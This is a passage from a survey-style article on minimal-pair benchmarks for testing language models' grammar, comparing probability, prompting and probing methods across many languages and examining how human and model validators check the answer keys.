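The balancing step prefers rare kinds of sentence. For a pair with the features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the verb form and whether there is an attractor, the chance of selection is proportional to

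1 / [P(x₁) × P(x₂) × …],

where each P is the share of pairs with that feature. If 10% of the pairs had an attractor and 90% did not, a pair with one would be nine times as likely to enter the set as an otherwise similar pair without one. This deals with the problem that Linzen and colleagues had found, that most natural sentences are easy. It reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321.

The set covers verb agreement in number for 90 languages, in person for 87 and in gender for 34, and participle agreement for fewer. Most of the languages are Indo-European, partly because these have more treebanks and partly because they are more likely to have this kind of agreement. Mandarin can't be included because it has no such agreement.

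### Accuracy and a language's share of the web

Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. The base versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion scored highest, both averaging 90.2%. They sorted the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Llama scored 81.1% on the 60% of languages with the least text, 93.9% on the next 30% and 97.8% on the 10% with the most.

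Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, repeated the test with newer models and a slightly smaller version of the set. Here are the scores of three base models, in percent:

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Examples | TinyAya (3.35 billion parameters) | Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
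| At most 10 million | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic | 62.1 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Welsh, Gujarati | 74.1 | 86.4 | 88.2 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | Dutch, Turkish | 88.0 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 |

Gemma 4 is almost perfect on the seven languages with the most text, but it gets only about two pairs in three right on the 36 with the least. (The scores are lower than in the original paper even for the same model. Gemma 3 averages 84.2% here and averaged 90.2% there, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.)

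Jumelet and colleagues tried to find out whether a model needs more text in a language or needs that language to make up a larger share of its training. They used Goldfish, a series of small models each trained on at most 1 gigabyte of text in a single language. Goldfish models exist for 70 of the 101 languages. They scored significantly higher than an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 39 of these and lower on 7. On 14 languages, they beat every other model in the comparison. Many of those languages have little text on the web, so a modest amount is enough to learn agreement if the model doesn't also have to learn a hundred other languages.

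The Romanian results are consistent with this. On the handwritten items of BLiMP-RO, two small Romanian models scored 90% and 92%, while the multilingual models EuroLLM and Salamandra both scored 82%. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that communities with little online text may gain more from their own regional models than from being included in a large multilingual one. That is a reasonable conclusion for grammar, but agreement pairs don't measure whether such a model would be useful for anything else.

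Factors other than a language's share of the web also affect how well models do. Models did worse when the correct verb form was split into more tokens than the wrong one, which puts languages at a disadvantage if the model's token vocabulary suits them badly. Agreement in person was easier than agreement in number or gender, probably because most first- and second-person subjects are pronouns, of which each language has only a few. Surprisingly, models did not do worse when the subject and verb were farther apart.

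### Many languages or many phenomena

A set limited to agreement can hide serious weaknesses in a language. Four ready-made models score between 94% and 98% on the 2,056 Romanian agreement pairs in MultiBLiMP, but between 82% and 92% on the handwritten items of BLiMP-RO. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) reports a larger gap in Ukrainian, with average scores of 95.1% on subject-verb agreement but 15.3% on the vocative, the form of a name used to address someone.

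For small models, though, testing agreement alone gives a fair picture of progress. The gain that Popa and colleagues measured for each tenfold increase in training text was almost the same on MultiBLiMP (8.3 points for GPT-2 and 9.0 for GPT-BERT) as on their own, broader set. Scores on the two sets diverge once a model has nearly mastered agreement, and then only the broader set can show the model's remaining errors.

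MultiBLiMP applies one definition of agreement to every language, so a researcher can compare a model's agreement scores in Welsh and Dutch, with some allowance for differences between the sentences. The "binding" categories in BLiMP-NL and BLiMP-RO, by contrast, test different things. MultiBLiMP also covers many languages that have no handwritten set. Jumelet and colleagues want to add more phenomena, but they expect difficulty with errors that a program can't produce by changing the form of one word. Violations of verb second in Dutch, clitic order in Romanian and islands in any language are all errors of this kind.

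Extraction can cover such phenomena in a language if experts write rules specific to that language. *RuBLiMP* (2024) searched parsed Russian text for suitable structures and edited the sentences with handwritten rules, producing 45 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each. Its sentences come from real text, as in MultiBLiMP, but its rules work only for Russian, so a set for another language would need its own experts and rules.

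## Probability, prompts and probes: three ways to test the same knowledge

The MultiBLiMP scores, like most of the scores so far, come from comparing the probabilities of two whole sentences. Researchers can also test the same pair by comparing probabilities at a single word, asking the model which sentence is better, or training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's internal representations. Whether a model passes on a phenomenon can depend on the method.

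### Whole sentences and single words

Warstadt and colleagues designed parts of BLiMP so that they could compare three ways of using probability:

- **Full-sentence method:** the usual comparison of whole sentences.
- **One-prefix method:** both sentences start the same way, and the right next word must be more probable than the wrong one. After *The cat*, for example, *eats* must beat *eat*.
- **Two-prefix method:** the sentences start differently and continue with the same word. *Eats* must be more probable after *The cat* than after *The cats*.

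The full-sentence score also includes the words after the error, and these can hide a model's preference for the wrong form. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of *The cats are numerous* and *The cats is numerous*. Suppose that after *The cats* a model gives *is* a probability of 2% and *are* 1%. Since *numerous* describes groups, the model might give it a probability of 1 in 1,000 after *are* and 1 in 100,000 after *is*. Then *are numerous* has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and *is numerous* 1 in 5 million. The model passes the item because the correct sentence is 50 times as probable, although it preferred the wrong verb.

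Later words can also overturn a model's correct preference at the critical word. This often happened with Transformer-XL, which therefore did much worse on binding and on two kinds of agreement under the full-sentence method. GPT-2, however, did better on binding when the score included the whole sentence. Averaged over many paradigms, the three methods gave similar results, so Warstadt and colleagues use the full-sentence method for BLiMP and recommend prefixes for detailed analysis.

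The prefix methods also work for fewer items, because the sentence has to become clearly good or bad exactly at the critical word. They can't compare *Which bikes is John fixing?* with *Which is John fixing bikes?*, because *Which is* could still begin a good sentence.

### The dispute over asking

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada published a test in which they asked three language models directly whether sentences were grammatical. Chen and Jumelet summarise the result as near-chance accuracy and a bias towards answering yes. These findings are consistent, since a model that always says yes scores 50% on a balanced set.

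Dentella, Leivada and two colleagues had already prompted GPT-3 about rare constructions and concluded that it did not understand even common words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, objected that a prompt tests both whether the model has learned a regularity and whether it can report on it. To test agreement directly, a researcher can compare the probabilities of *is* and *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*. A prompt might instead quote those words and ask which word is most likely to come next. The two methods would give the same probabilities if the model could report on itself perfectly, but there is no guarantee that it can.

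Hu and Levy tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with up to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. To test grammar, they used 345 sentence pairs made from SyntaxGym suites and 390 from BLiMP. One experiment showed the model a single sentence and asked whether it was good English. Another showed both sentences in a pair and asked which was better. Each question had three wordings.

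Probabilities were almost always at least as accurate as answers to prompts. The answers also matched the probabilities less well the further the task was from predicting the next word. Every model that scored above chance did better when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one. Prompts with both sentences are the fairer comparison, because the probability method always uses both, and probabilities were still more accurate in that experiment.

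Hu and Levy conclude that failing on prompts doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned a regularity. They suggest that a model's probabilities correspond to what linguists call competence (knowledge of the language) and its answers to performance (what a speaker does with that knowledge). The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction doesn't apply to models, because a person can correct an agreement mistake given more time but a model can't, so its mistakes show what it knows. Hu and Levy point out that examples in the prompt, or a chance to write out reasoning first, can correct a model's mistakes too.

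Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues answered the published study in 2024. According to Chen and Jumelet, they showed that models agree with human judgments much better when researchers compare probabilities. Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that comparing probabilities holds models to a different standard than people. Hu and Levy have the better argument about whether a model has learned a regularity, since a model can't do well on probabilities merely by being good at answering questions. But their evidence comes from six early models, and larger models behave differently.

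### Larger models do better when asked

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran both methods on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 670 BLiMP pairs, ten from each paradigm, and 378 pairs based on examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*. They tried eight prompts and presented the sentences in both orders to cancel any preference for one position.

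Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored higher when tested with probabilities, and larger ones scored higher when tested with prompts. Most models were accurate under both methods, but the two methods' answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement. If both methods get 90% of pairs right, a kappa of 0.25 means they disagree on about 13.5% of pairs, and only about a third of the pairs one method gets wrong are also wrong under the other. So a model can have the same overall score under both methods but be weak on different phenomena.

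Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start. They found no such advantage, and concluded that the knowledge behind prompted answers is real but distinct from the knowledge a model uses to assign probabilities.

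Chen and Jumelet say this shows that chat models retain grammatical knowledge they can't state. That fits the smaller models, but the largest ones gave correct answers that their probabilities did not reflect.

### Four methods in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet tested base and post-trained models on the agreement pairs in MultiBLiMP, using four methods. They scored the two sentences with no cue, after an English cue naming the language, and after a similar cue in the language itself. They also asked the models in English which of the two sentences was correct. Post-trained models have had further training to follow instructions and suit users' preferences. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the largest model in each of six families.

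| Method | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, sentences alone | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Probability after an English cue | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| Probability after a cue in the language | 84.0 | 80.6 |
| Question in English | 70.1 | 69.6 |

The cues helped most in languages with little text on the web, so the probability of a sentence without a cue probably underestimates what models know about these languages. Chen and Jumelet emphasise the value of writing the cue in the language itself, but on average the English cue helped almost as much. Most of the gain seems to come from telling the model which language to expect.

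Asking the question gave very different results for different models. The post-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 57.3% when asked and 79.2% by probability. The post-trained Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 82.3% when asked and 76.1% by probability. On the same pairs, Gemma is therefore 25 points ahead of Llama when the models are asked and about 3 points behind by probability.

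Chen and Jumelet call the difference between accuracy measured by probability and by questions the "inarticulate gap". In post-trained Gemma 3 models, the gap for the languages with the most text is 23 points for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. For the languages with the least text, it is only 3 to 5 points, because the models score close to chance on them under both methods.

### Ukrainian answers that depend on position

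Chen and Jumelet balanced the positions over the whole set but asked about each pair in only one order, so they couldn't tell whether a model prefers answer 1. Babarytskyi and colleagues measured this preference on 1,444 Ukrainian pairs with 19 models of up to about 12 billion parameters. They asked in Ukrainian which of two sentences, labelled A and B, follows the standard language, and asked again with the sentences swapped. They also scored the pairs by probability, with and without dividing by the number of tokens. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

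| Phenomenon | Pairs | Probability | Probability per token | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 300 | 95.1 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| Adjective agreement | 300 | 86.9 | 82.2 | 78.5 |
| Noun form after a numeral | 300 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 75.6 |
| Case required by a verb | 60 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Calques (expressions modelled on Russian) | 184 | 77.3 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Vocative | 300 | 15.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 |

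Dividing by length lowered five scores and raised the vocative score, partly because the vocative forms are about half a token longer on average. Lapa, a 12-billion-parameter base model adapted to Ukrainian, got 56% of the vocative pairs right by total probability and 95% by probability per token. Some of the second score may come from a bias towards longer sentences. But the multilingual models averaged only 22.7% with the same correction, so Lapa must have learned something about the vocative from its extra Ukrainian text.

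The models were asked to choose between the two sentences in each pair, which were shown in both orders. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs, because they named the same letter almost every time, whichever sentence it labelled. Picking letters at random would give the same sentence about half the time. Only four models exceeded 60%, and all four had been trained to follow instructions.

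Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that prompted accuracy is uninformative for the inconsistent models. Their clearest example is the base version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which scored 84.6% on the question but was consistent on only 19% of pairs. They overstate the case when they call its high score a product of arithmetic, because their scoring cancels a fixed preference for a letter. Suppose a model favours the letter A by 3 units of log-probability and the standard sentence by 1. Its margin for the standard sentence is 4 when that sentence is A and −2 when it is B. The average is 1, which counts as correct, although the model answers A both times. A model with only a preference for A would score about 50%. Gemma's answers would be useless to a person asking the question once, but its probabilities for the two letters contain information about Ukrainian grammar.

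Probability and prompting may also test different things here, because the answer key follows an official standard, as in the Quebec French set. For example, usage handbooks recommend *porushyty pytannia* for "raise an issue", but journalists commonly write *pidniaty pytannia*. The multilingual models gave the recommended form the higher probability only 16% of the time.

Prompting and total probability gave very different results for the instruction-tuned version of Lapa. When prompted, it got only 20 of the 1,444 pairs wrong, so it must have got at least 280 of the 300 vocative pairs right (93%). By total probability, it got 58% of them right. The model can identify the standard form of address but often gives the other form a higher probability. Whether it has learned the vocative depends on whether that means knowing the standard form or being likely to use it.

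Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the two methods pair by pair for the four models that gave consistent answers. The overall difference was not statistically significant for three of them. The fourth, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, got 10.4% of pairs right only when tested by probability and 6.9% right only when asked.

### Holmes: reading phenomena off a model's representations

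As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers. A probe takes these numbers as input and learns from labelled examples to predict, say, a word's part of speech. Researchers freeze the model, so only the probe learns.

Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, reviewed 274 studies of this kind. The studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but only part-of-speech tagging had been tried on more than a fifth of the models. Holmes groups 208 datasets under 66 phenomena of five types. The sentence *And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air* illustrates a label for each type.

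| Type | Phenomenon | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | Subject-verb agreement | Correct (wrong if *were* replaces *was*) |
| Syntax | Part of speech of *cucumber* | Singular noun |
| Semantics | Semantic role of *into the air* | Direction |
| Reasoning | Negation | No negation |
| Discourse | Place in a tree of rhetorical relations | Satellite (a supporting part) |

Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on the last-layer representations of 59 models. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. This restriction matters because a sentence's representation contains information about its words, and a more powerful classifier might work out agreement from that information by itself. Its success would then show little about the model.

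As a check, probes were also trained on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only predict well by memorising examples. The F1 score, which combines the share of a label's cases that the probe finds with the share of its findings that are right, was on average 0.31 higher with the real labels than with the random ones.

The probes did better on morphology and syntax than on semantics, reasoning and discourse. Small BERT-type models did better than GPT-type models, which process text only from left to right. On the 20 most common words in the part-of-speech data, even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT, with about 110 million. Llama 2 can surely identify *the* as a determiner, but at the start of a sentence, a GPT-type model must represent *the* before processing the words that follow, and the probe gets only this representation. Holmes scores are therefore safer for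 comparing models of the same type.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information about a phenomenon from a model's representations, but not that the model uses this information to predict the next word. To test that, researchers have to change the representations and see whether the prediction changes, as Kumon and Yanaka did when they copied activations from the model's run on one sentence into its run on the paired sentence.

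He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, nevertheless treat probes as a reliable ground truth for linguistic competence. They used prompts, probabilities and probes to test the base and chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on minimal pairs. On syntax, the average score was 56.1% with prompts and 97% with probes, and scores from probabilities usually fell in between. If they are right, the probabilities that Hu and Levy identified with competence underestimate it, as prompts do.

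To correct for easy tasks, He and colleagues replaced each sentence's representation with a fixed random vector, trained the same classifier on these vectors, and called its score R. They then multiplied the real probe's score by 2(1 − R). An R of 0.5 leaves the real score unchanged, and an R of 0.6 lowers it by a fifth.

This control shows whether a classifier can succeed by memorising sentences. But a random vector has no information about the words in a sentence, so the control can't detect a probe that relies on a shortcut such as the position of a certain word. That is a risk with BLiMP, since Vázquez Martínez and colleagues solved an average of 84.4% of its pairs with simple handwritten rules. A probe trains on labelled sentences of the same kind as those in the test, so it can find such rules, while the prompted model gets no examples. Part of the gap between 56.1% and 97% may therefore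 reflect what the probe learned in training.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing. He and colleagues plotted the differences between Llama 2's representations of good and bad sentences. In the middle layers, these differences formed separate clusters for syntax, morphology and the interface between syntax and meaning, but in the last layer the clusters were no longer separate. A probe limited to the last layer, like those in Holmes, could therefore miss information present in earlier layers.

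Models scored lower on meaning than on grammar with all three methods. To test meaning, He and colleagues used pairs such as *A whisk adds air to a mixture* and *A cup adds air to a mixture*. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single score that grammar is easier for models than meaning.

### What instruction training does to grammar

The methods give different answers about whether training a base model to follow instructions damages its grammar. Probability scores usually fall. Accuracy on the Ukrainian pairs fell in five of six multilingual models, and Chen and Jumelet found a drop in all six model families they compared. The largest drop was in Gemma 4. Of all the pairs, 14.5% went from right to wrong after the training and 2.9% went from wrong to right. For example, the trained model preferred the ungrammatical *Many details remains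 to be worked out*. The new errors tended to be on pairs where the base model's preference had been weak.

Instruction training did little damage to probe results. In a study by He and colleagues, probe scores did not change significantly, but prompted scores on grammar clearly improved. Waldis and colleagues compared models by how often they beat other models, and found that instruction training raised this rate by an average of 10 points on morphology and 5 on syntax, but lowered it by 3 on semantics.

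Post-training more likely changed which words the models tend to produce than erased their grammar. Gemma 4's score fell 9.5 points when measured by probability but only 2 when measured by prompting. Part of the drop may also come from the test, since Chen and Jumelet gave base models plain text and post-trained models the same sentences in a chat format. An isolated sentence is unusual in a chat, and its probability may be a poor guide to how the model writes.

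### Knowing facts about grammar

A person can speak English fluently without being able to say how many consonants it has. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this explicit knowledge about languages. The researchers turned 192 features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database on 2,660 languages, into multiple-choice questions, such as whether a language has the same word for "hand" and "arm", or how large its consonant inventory is. The models had to pick an option without explaining it.

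GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 36.7% over the features, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) averaged 26.5%, and Gemma 3 (27 billion) averaged 24.6%. Chance is 23.4%, so Gemma was only about one point better, although Arčon and colleagues say that all three did well above chance. Always choosing the most common answer for each feature would have scored 53.9%.

GPT-4o did best on vocabulary and on verbal categories such as tense. It was weak on phonology, sign languages and the structure of noun phrases. Scores for GPT-4o and Gemma were higher in areas of grammar that get more Google hits (correlations of 0.72 and 0.57), but Llama's scores showed almost no such correlation (0.05).

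Scores also depended heavily on the language. In a sample of 100 well-documented languages, GPT-4o got 70% of the questions about English right and 25% of those about Maricopa, a Native American language. Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could reason before answering.

Even in English, language models are much better at using the language than at answering explicit questions about it. Llama 3.3 answered 50.3% of the English questions correctly, while a base model of the same size from the Llama 3 series gets 99% of the English agreement pairs in MultiBLiMP right. The two tests cover different features, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently write a language well without being able to describe it well.

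### What each method allows one to say

A score on a phenomenon supports different claims depending on how the researcher obtained it.

| Method | A high score supports the claim that | A low score may instead come from |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sentence probability | The model tends to prefer the good sentences | Length, later words, or an answer key that differs from common usage |
| Probability at one word | The model expects the right form at that point | A cue it would use later in the sentence, or word frequency |
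| Question about a pair, in both orders | The model can tell which sentence is better when asked | Trouble with the question or a preference for one position |
| Probe | The information is present in the representations | The wrong layer, or information too complex for a linear probe |
| Question about a rule | The model knows the fact about the language | Little text about the language, or unfamiliar terms |

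Showing that a model hasn't learned a phenomenon takes more than one of these tests. The evidence that multilingual models don't use the Ukrainian vocative correctly is fairly convincing, because they score far below chance both by total probability and by probability per token. Showing whether they also don't know the rule would require consistent answers to questions about the vocative.

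## Checking the labels against human judgments

All of these methods mark a model against an answer key, so a low score can also mean that the key is wrong. In most sets of minimal pairs, a linguist decides which sentence is good. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, note that experiments have replicated the overwhelming majority of linguists' English judgments in a syntax textbook and in articles from *Linguistic Inquiry*. But a linguist who writes a template never sees most of the sentences it produces, and a correct rule can still produce pairs that ordinary speakers judge differently. Builders therefore show some or all of the pairs to native speakers.

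Papers on these checks often use "label" to mean the answer key, not the phenomenon label.

### BLiMP's check

Warstadt and colleagues took five of the 1,000 pairs in each paradigm and showed each pair to 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers had to be in the United States and describe themselves as native speakers of English. They saw both sentences and chose one, as the models do. Workers earned 25 cents for five judgments, which took a minute or two. Each batch included a question to catch inattentive workers and a hidden field to catch bots. The 67 paradigms required 6,700 judgments.

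The builders kept a paradigm if most of the workers agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, and they dropped two paradigms that failed this test. In the published paradigms, the majority agreed with the label on 323 of 335 pairs (96.4%). Each of these paradigms could have at most one pair on which the majority disagreed, so the 12 disagreements come from 12 different paradigms.

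Individual workers agreed with the key less often, in 88.6% of their judgments. Careless mistakes can't explain both figures. If every worker had an 88.6% chance of choosing the intended sentence in every pair, that sentence would fail to get a majority of 20 workers in only about one pair in 50,000. This happened in 12 of the 335 pairs, so the disagreement is concentrated on certain pairs, where something about the sentences led people away from the intended answer.

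### What five pairs out of 1,000 can show

A sample this small can easily miss a template that is only sometimes wrong. The table gives the chance that a paradigm passes the four-out-of-five rule when a given share of its pairs are faulty, assuming that workers always reject the key on a faulty pair and accept it on a sound one.

| Faulty pairs in the paradigm | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 98% |
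| 100 of 1,000 | 92% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 74% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 53% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 19% |

Even if people agree with the labels on all five pairs checked, many of the paradigm's other pairs could be faulty. A paradigm with 450 faulty pairs out of 1,000 would pass this check about one time in 20.

The check is more informative about BLiMP as a whole, because it pools 335 pairs. Twelve failures suggest that speakers would reject the key on roughly 2 to 6% of all the pairs, or about 1,400 to 4,100 of the 67,000. That hardly affects an overall score of 80%. It could greatly affect the score on a single paradigm that contains many of the faulty pairs, and the check can't identify those paradigms.

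### The human baseline

Warstadt and colleagues compare models with the individual figure of 88.6%, which they call the more conservative measure. It is also fairer, because a model answers each pair once, as a single worker does, while a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes among 20 people. A majority vote would also be of little use for comparing paradigms, because with five pairs each and a four-out-of-five rule, every paradigm would score either 80% or 100%.

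Scores for individual paradigms vary much more, from 61% to 99%. The lowest is for an island paradigm that pairs *Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed* with *Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain*. The first sentence asks whom the touring embarrassed, and the second tries to ask whom the women toured. Few people can work this out quickly, and both sentences use *have* where most speakers would want *has*. The paradigm still passed, because a small majority on each pair is enough. GPT-2 scored 35% on it, below the human score. A model that scored 70% would beat the human baseline, but on sentences that people find barely readable.

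Scores above the human score of 88.6% can therefore be meaningful. The human score was lowered by real disagreement with the key, by difficult sentences, and by lapses among people paid five cents a judgment. When Popa and colleagues tested their handwritten Romanian pairs on 260 people, mostly students, individuals chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. Part of the difference arises because they left out 13 items they later found to be flawed and eight that had no consistent key.

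Human scores also vary between groups of people. Popa and colleagues used ten of their pairs in two experiments, each with at least 50 participants. One group chose the intended sentence 97.2% of the time and the other 93.0%. Because of this variation, and because BLiMP's human scores are based on five pairs per paradigm, a difference of a few points between a model and people on one BLiMP phenomenon is weak evidence that either is better.

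*QFrBLiMP* uses the majority answer of 12 judges as its human baseline, so its human scores aren't comparable with BLiMP's. Reports of human scores need to include how many people's judgments went into each answer. This also applies to the GLUE diagnostic set, where six researchers disagreed with the key on about one item in eight.

### Choosing a sentence or rating it

BLiMP checks its labels with a forced choice, in which a person sees both sentences and has to pick one as more acceptable. The alternative is to have people rate single sentences on a scale. Schutze and Sprouse (2011) treat acceptability as a perception, which researchers can measure only through people's reports, so the form of the question affects the result.

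Forced choice is simple and sensitive. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman note that it has become a standard way to test whether the judgments in syntax articles can be replicated. Ratings give people more freedom, but people may not use the numbers consistently. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024) therefore adds a forced-choice task to two rating tasks.

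But as the Romanian pairs on mood and null subjects showed, a forced choice doesn't measure how good or bad each sentence is. Suppose people would rate the sentences in one pair 6.5 and 1.5 out of 7, and those in another 3.6 and 3.2. If nearly everyone shares the small preference in the second pair, about 95% may choose the intended sentence in each pair, even though the second has no clearly good sentence.

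For the Dutch set, BLiMP-NL, native speakers rated sentences from 1 to 7, and each person saw only one sentence of a pair. This prevents people from noticing the contrast and answering according to a rule they learned at school. But the two sentences of a pair were therefore rated by different people, some of whom give higher numbers in general. Researchers can correct for this by expressing each rating relative to the average and spread of that person's ratings.

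Popa and colleagues had people judge 6,000 sentence pairs written by a language model. Each judge said whether only the intended sentence was correct, both were, or neither was, and marked a preference if both were. Two people who judged the same pair agreed on whether to accept it 97.4% of the time.

| Set | Pairs judged | Judges | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 5 per paradigm | 20 per pair | Choose a sentence |
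| QFrBLiMP | All | 12 per pair | Choose a sentence |
| BLiMP-NL | 756 in the public ratings | Typically 20 for a good sentence, 10 for a bad one | Rate one sentence |
| BLiMP-RO, handwritten | All | 50 to 56 per pair | Choose a sentence |
| BLiMP-RO, generated | All | 2 or 3 per pair | One correct, both or neither |

These checks all test only whether people agree with the answer. A worker who rejects *The truck has ever tipped over* confirms that the sentence is bad but not that *ever* is the reason. Popa and colleagues mention one exception, the Russian set RuBLiMP, whose builders also tested the phenomenon label by asking linguistics students whether each pair isolates its intended contrast.

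### Pairs on which people split

In one BLiMP pair, workers chose between *James is pleasant to flee from* and *James is apt to flee from*. The template's rule correctly marks only the first as acceptable. In the first sentence, James is the person others flee from, so nothing is missing after *from*. In the second, James is the one who flees, and *from* has no object. Yet exactly half of the workers chose the second sentence.

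The study that reports this split suggests that both forms may be in use, but the meaning is a likelier reason. People rarely describe fleeing from someone as pleasant, while it is easy to imagine someone who is apt to flee, and a quick reader may not notice the missing object. If so, the split reflects how odd the first sentence is and is weak evidence about the grammar of *apt*. Ratings would help by showing whether people find both sentences bad.

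In other pairs, both sentences are good. The Quebec French set marks *La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête* ("Most of Pierre's friends are organizing a party") as better than the same sentence with the singular verb *organise*. Half of the judges disagreed. The verb can agree with *amis* or with *majorité*, and French speakers use both forms.

Dialect differences cause similar disputes. BLiMP follows mainstream American and British English, so it labels *Suzy don't lie* as bad, although the sentence is normal in many dialects. Warstadt and colleagues warn that the set could penalize a model that has learned one of those dialects. Recruiting more judges doesn't solve this problem, because it only replaces the linguist's dialect with the majority's.

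In the Quebec French judgments, agreement varied by phenomenon. On average, 86.3% of the votes on a pair matched the majority vote. The figure was 96.1% for the choice between the verb endings *-é* and *-er*, which sound the same and which children learn to distinguish at school. It was 69.8% for "orphan prepositions", which stand without an object. Since this measure can't fall below 50%, 69.8% is closer to an even split than it looks. The measure also compares the judges with each other, not with the official answers, so a phenomenon on which everyone rejected the official answer would score 100%.

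The 12 judges were not entirely independent of the key either. Before they started, the researchers gave them 15 practice pairs, then feedback on their answers and advice about which phenomena to be careful with. This probably reduced careless mistakes, but it may also have moved their answers towards the key.

### Language models as judges

Judging every pair takes native speakers many hours, and they can be hard to find for smaller languages. Builders could ask a large language model to do it instead. In November 2026, Guofang Tang and Zheng Qu tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*.

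Tang and Qu needed test sets with every person's choice published and found two, one with 348 BLiMP pairs judged by 19 to 21 people each and one with 1,693 Quebec French pairs judged by 12 each. (The BLiMP file has 70 paradigm labels, so it probably includes paradigms that are not in the published set.) They call the share of judges who chose the intended sentence the pair's support, and they class a pair as "label not supported", or unsupported, if its support is 50% or less. In the BLiMP data, 19 pairs (5.5%) are unsupported, including the one about James, as are 112 of the French pairs (6.6%). They stress that an unsupported pair isn't necessarily faulty, for the same reasons that such pairs are disputable.

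The validators were Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each did the task in two ways:

- **Forced choice:** the model picked the better sentence of each pair, and flagged the pair if it picked the unintended one.
- **Rating:** the model rated every sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing its partner in the same request, and flagged the pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating.

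A majority vote of the three forced-choice models made a seventh validator.

To find out how many human judges a model can match, Tang and Qu shuffled the judges of each pair 1,000 times. Each time, they treated the first one, three and five judges as panels, and scored both the panels and the models against the answer from the remaining judges. They preregistered the measures and the rules for interpreting them, locking the first plan before any validator had produced an answer and the plan for the second part before scoring any of the models under test.

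### High agreement, few faults found

The table shows the results on BLiMP. Recall is the share of unsupported pairs that a judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged pairs that are unsupported.

| Judge | Agreement with the other judges' majority | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
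| Models, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |
| Models, rating | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |

The forced-choice models agree with the majority more often than five people do, but only about as often as a validator that approved every pair without reading it. Such a validator would agree about 94.5% of the time, because only 5.5% of the pairs are unsupported. The models almost always agree with the key, so they miss most of the unsupported pairs that a check is supposed to find. None of the seven validators flagged the pair about James.

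One person finds far more of these pairs but also flags many others by mistake. Adding more people improves precision but not recall, probably because people are almost evenly split on many unsupported pairs, and a panel of any size will miss about half of those.

When the models rated sentences separately, they found about as many unsupported pairs as a person did, but across the two sets they also flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs that at least three quarters of the judges supported. Showing the model the key and asking whether native speakers would agree with it didn't help much. On F1, which combines recall and precision, the best validator on each set did slightly better than one person and worse than three people.

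These figures are rough because BLiMP has only 19 unsupported pairs. Each pair is worth about 5 points of recall, so the gap between the forced-choice models at 9% and 20% is two pairs. The best validator's F1 was 0.077 below that of three people, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.304 to +0.150. The preregistered rule required the whole interval to be below zero, and Tang and Qu call the result a "weak pass". They excluded the French data from this test because two random halves of its judges agreed too little about which pairs had strong support.

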